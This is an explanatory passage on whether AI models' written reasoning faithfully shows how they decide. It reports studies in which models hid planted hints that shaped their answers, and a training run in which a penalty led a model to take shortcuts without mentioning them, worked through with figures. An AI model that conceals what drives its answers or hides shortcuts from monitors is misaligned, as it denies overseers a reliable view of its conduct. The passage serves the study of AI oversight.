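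Clearer presentation can also mislead readers. *HoT* (2025) tested highlighted reasoning, in which the model marks the facts in a question and where its answer uses them. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but also made people more likely to accept wrong ones. Highlights show that the answer mentions the facts, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence that it uses them correctly.

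### Written reasoning is not a record of how the model decided

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader can treat this text as an argument and check each step. If every step holds, the conclusion holds too, however the model reached it. This is why nobody needs to know how a model found a proof that Lean has accepted.

Reading the text as a true account of how the model reached its answer is much riskier. The model produces its reasoning one word at a time, through internal calculations that the text does not record. The words it has already written affect what it writes next, but so can things it never mentions. If the reasoning includes "I compared both years' accounts", a reader can check the trace to see whether the model did so.

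To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These models are old now, and the rates will differ in newer ones.

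Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

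Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, if the percentages are shares of all shortcuts over the same number of tasks. For every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, there would have been about 55 afterwards, a fall of 45%. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen further, from 89 to 35, while the number of hidden shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 20.

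Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can follow that policy and still train for readable solutions by separating the model's working from its final solution. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a single text that served as both. With separate texts, the developer can reward a clear solution and leave the working alone, so that a monitor still has some chance of seeing a shortcut in the working.
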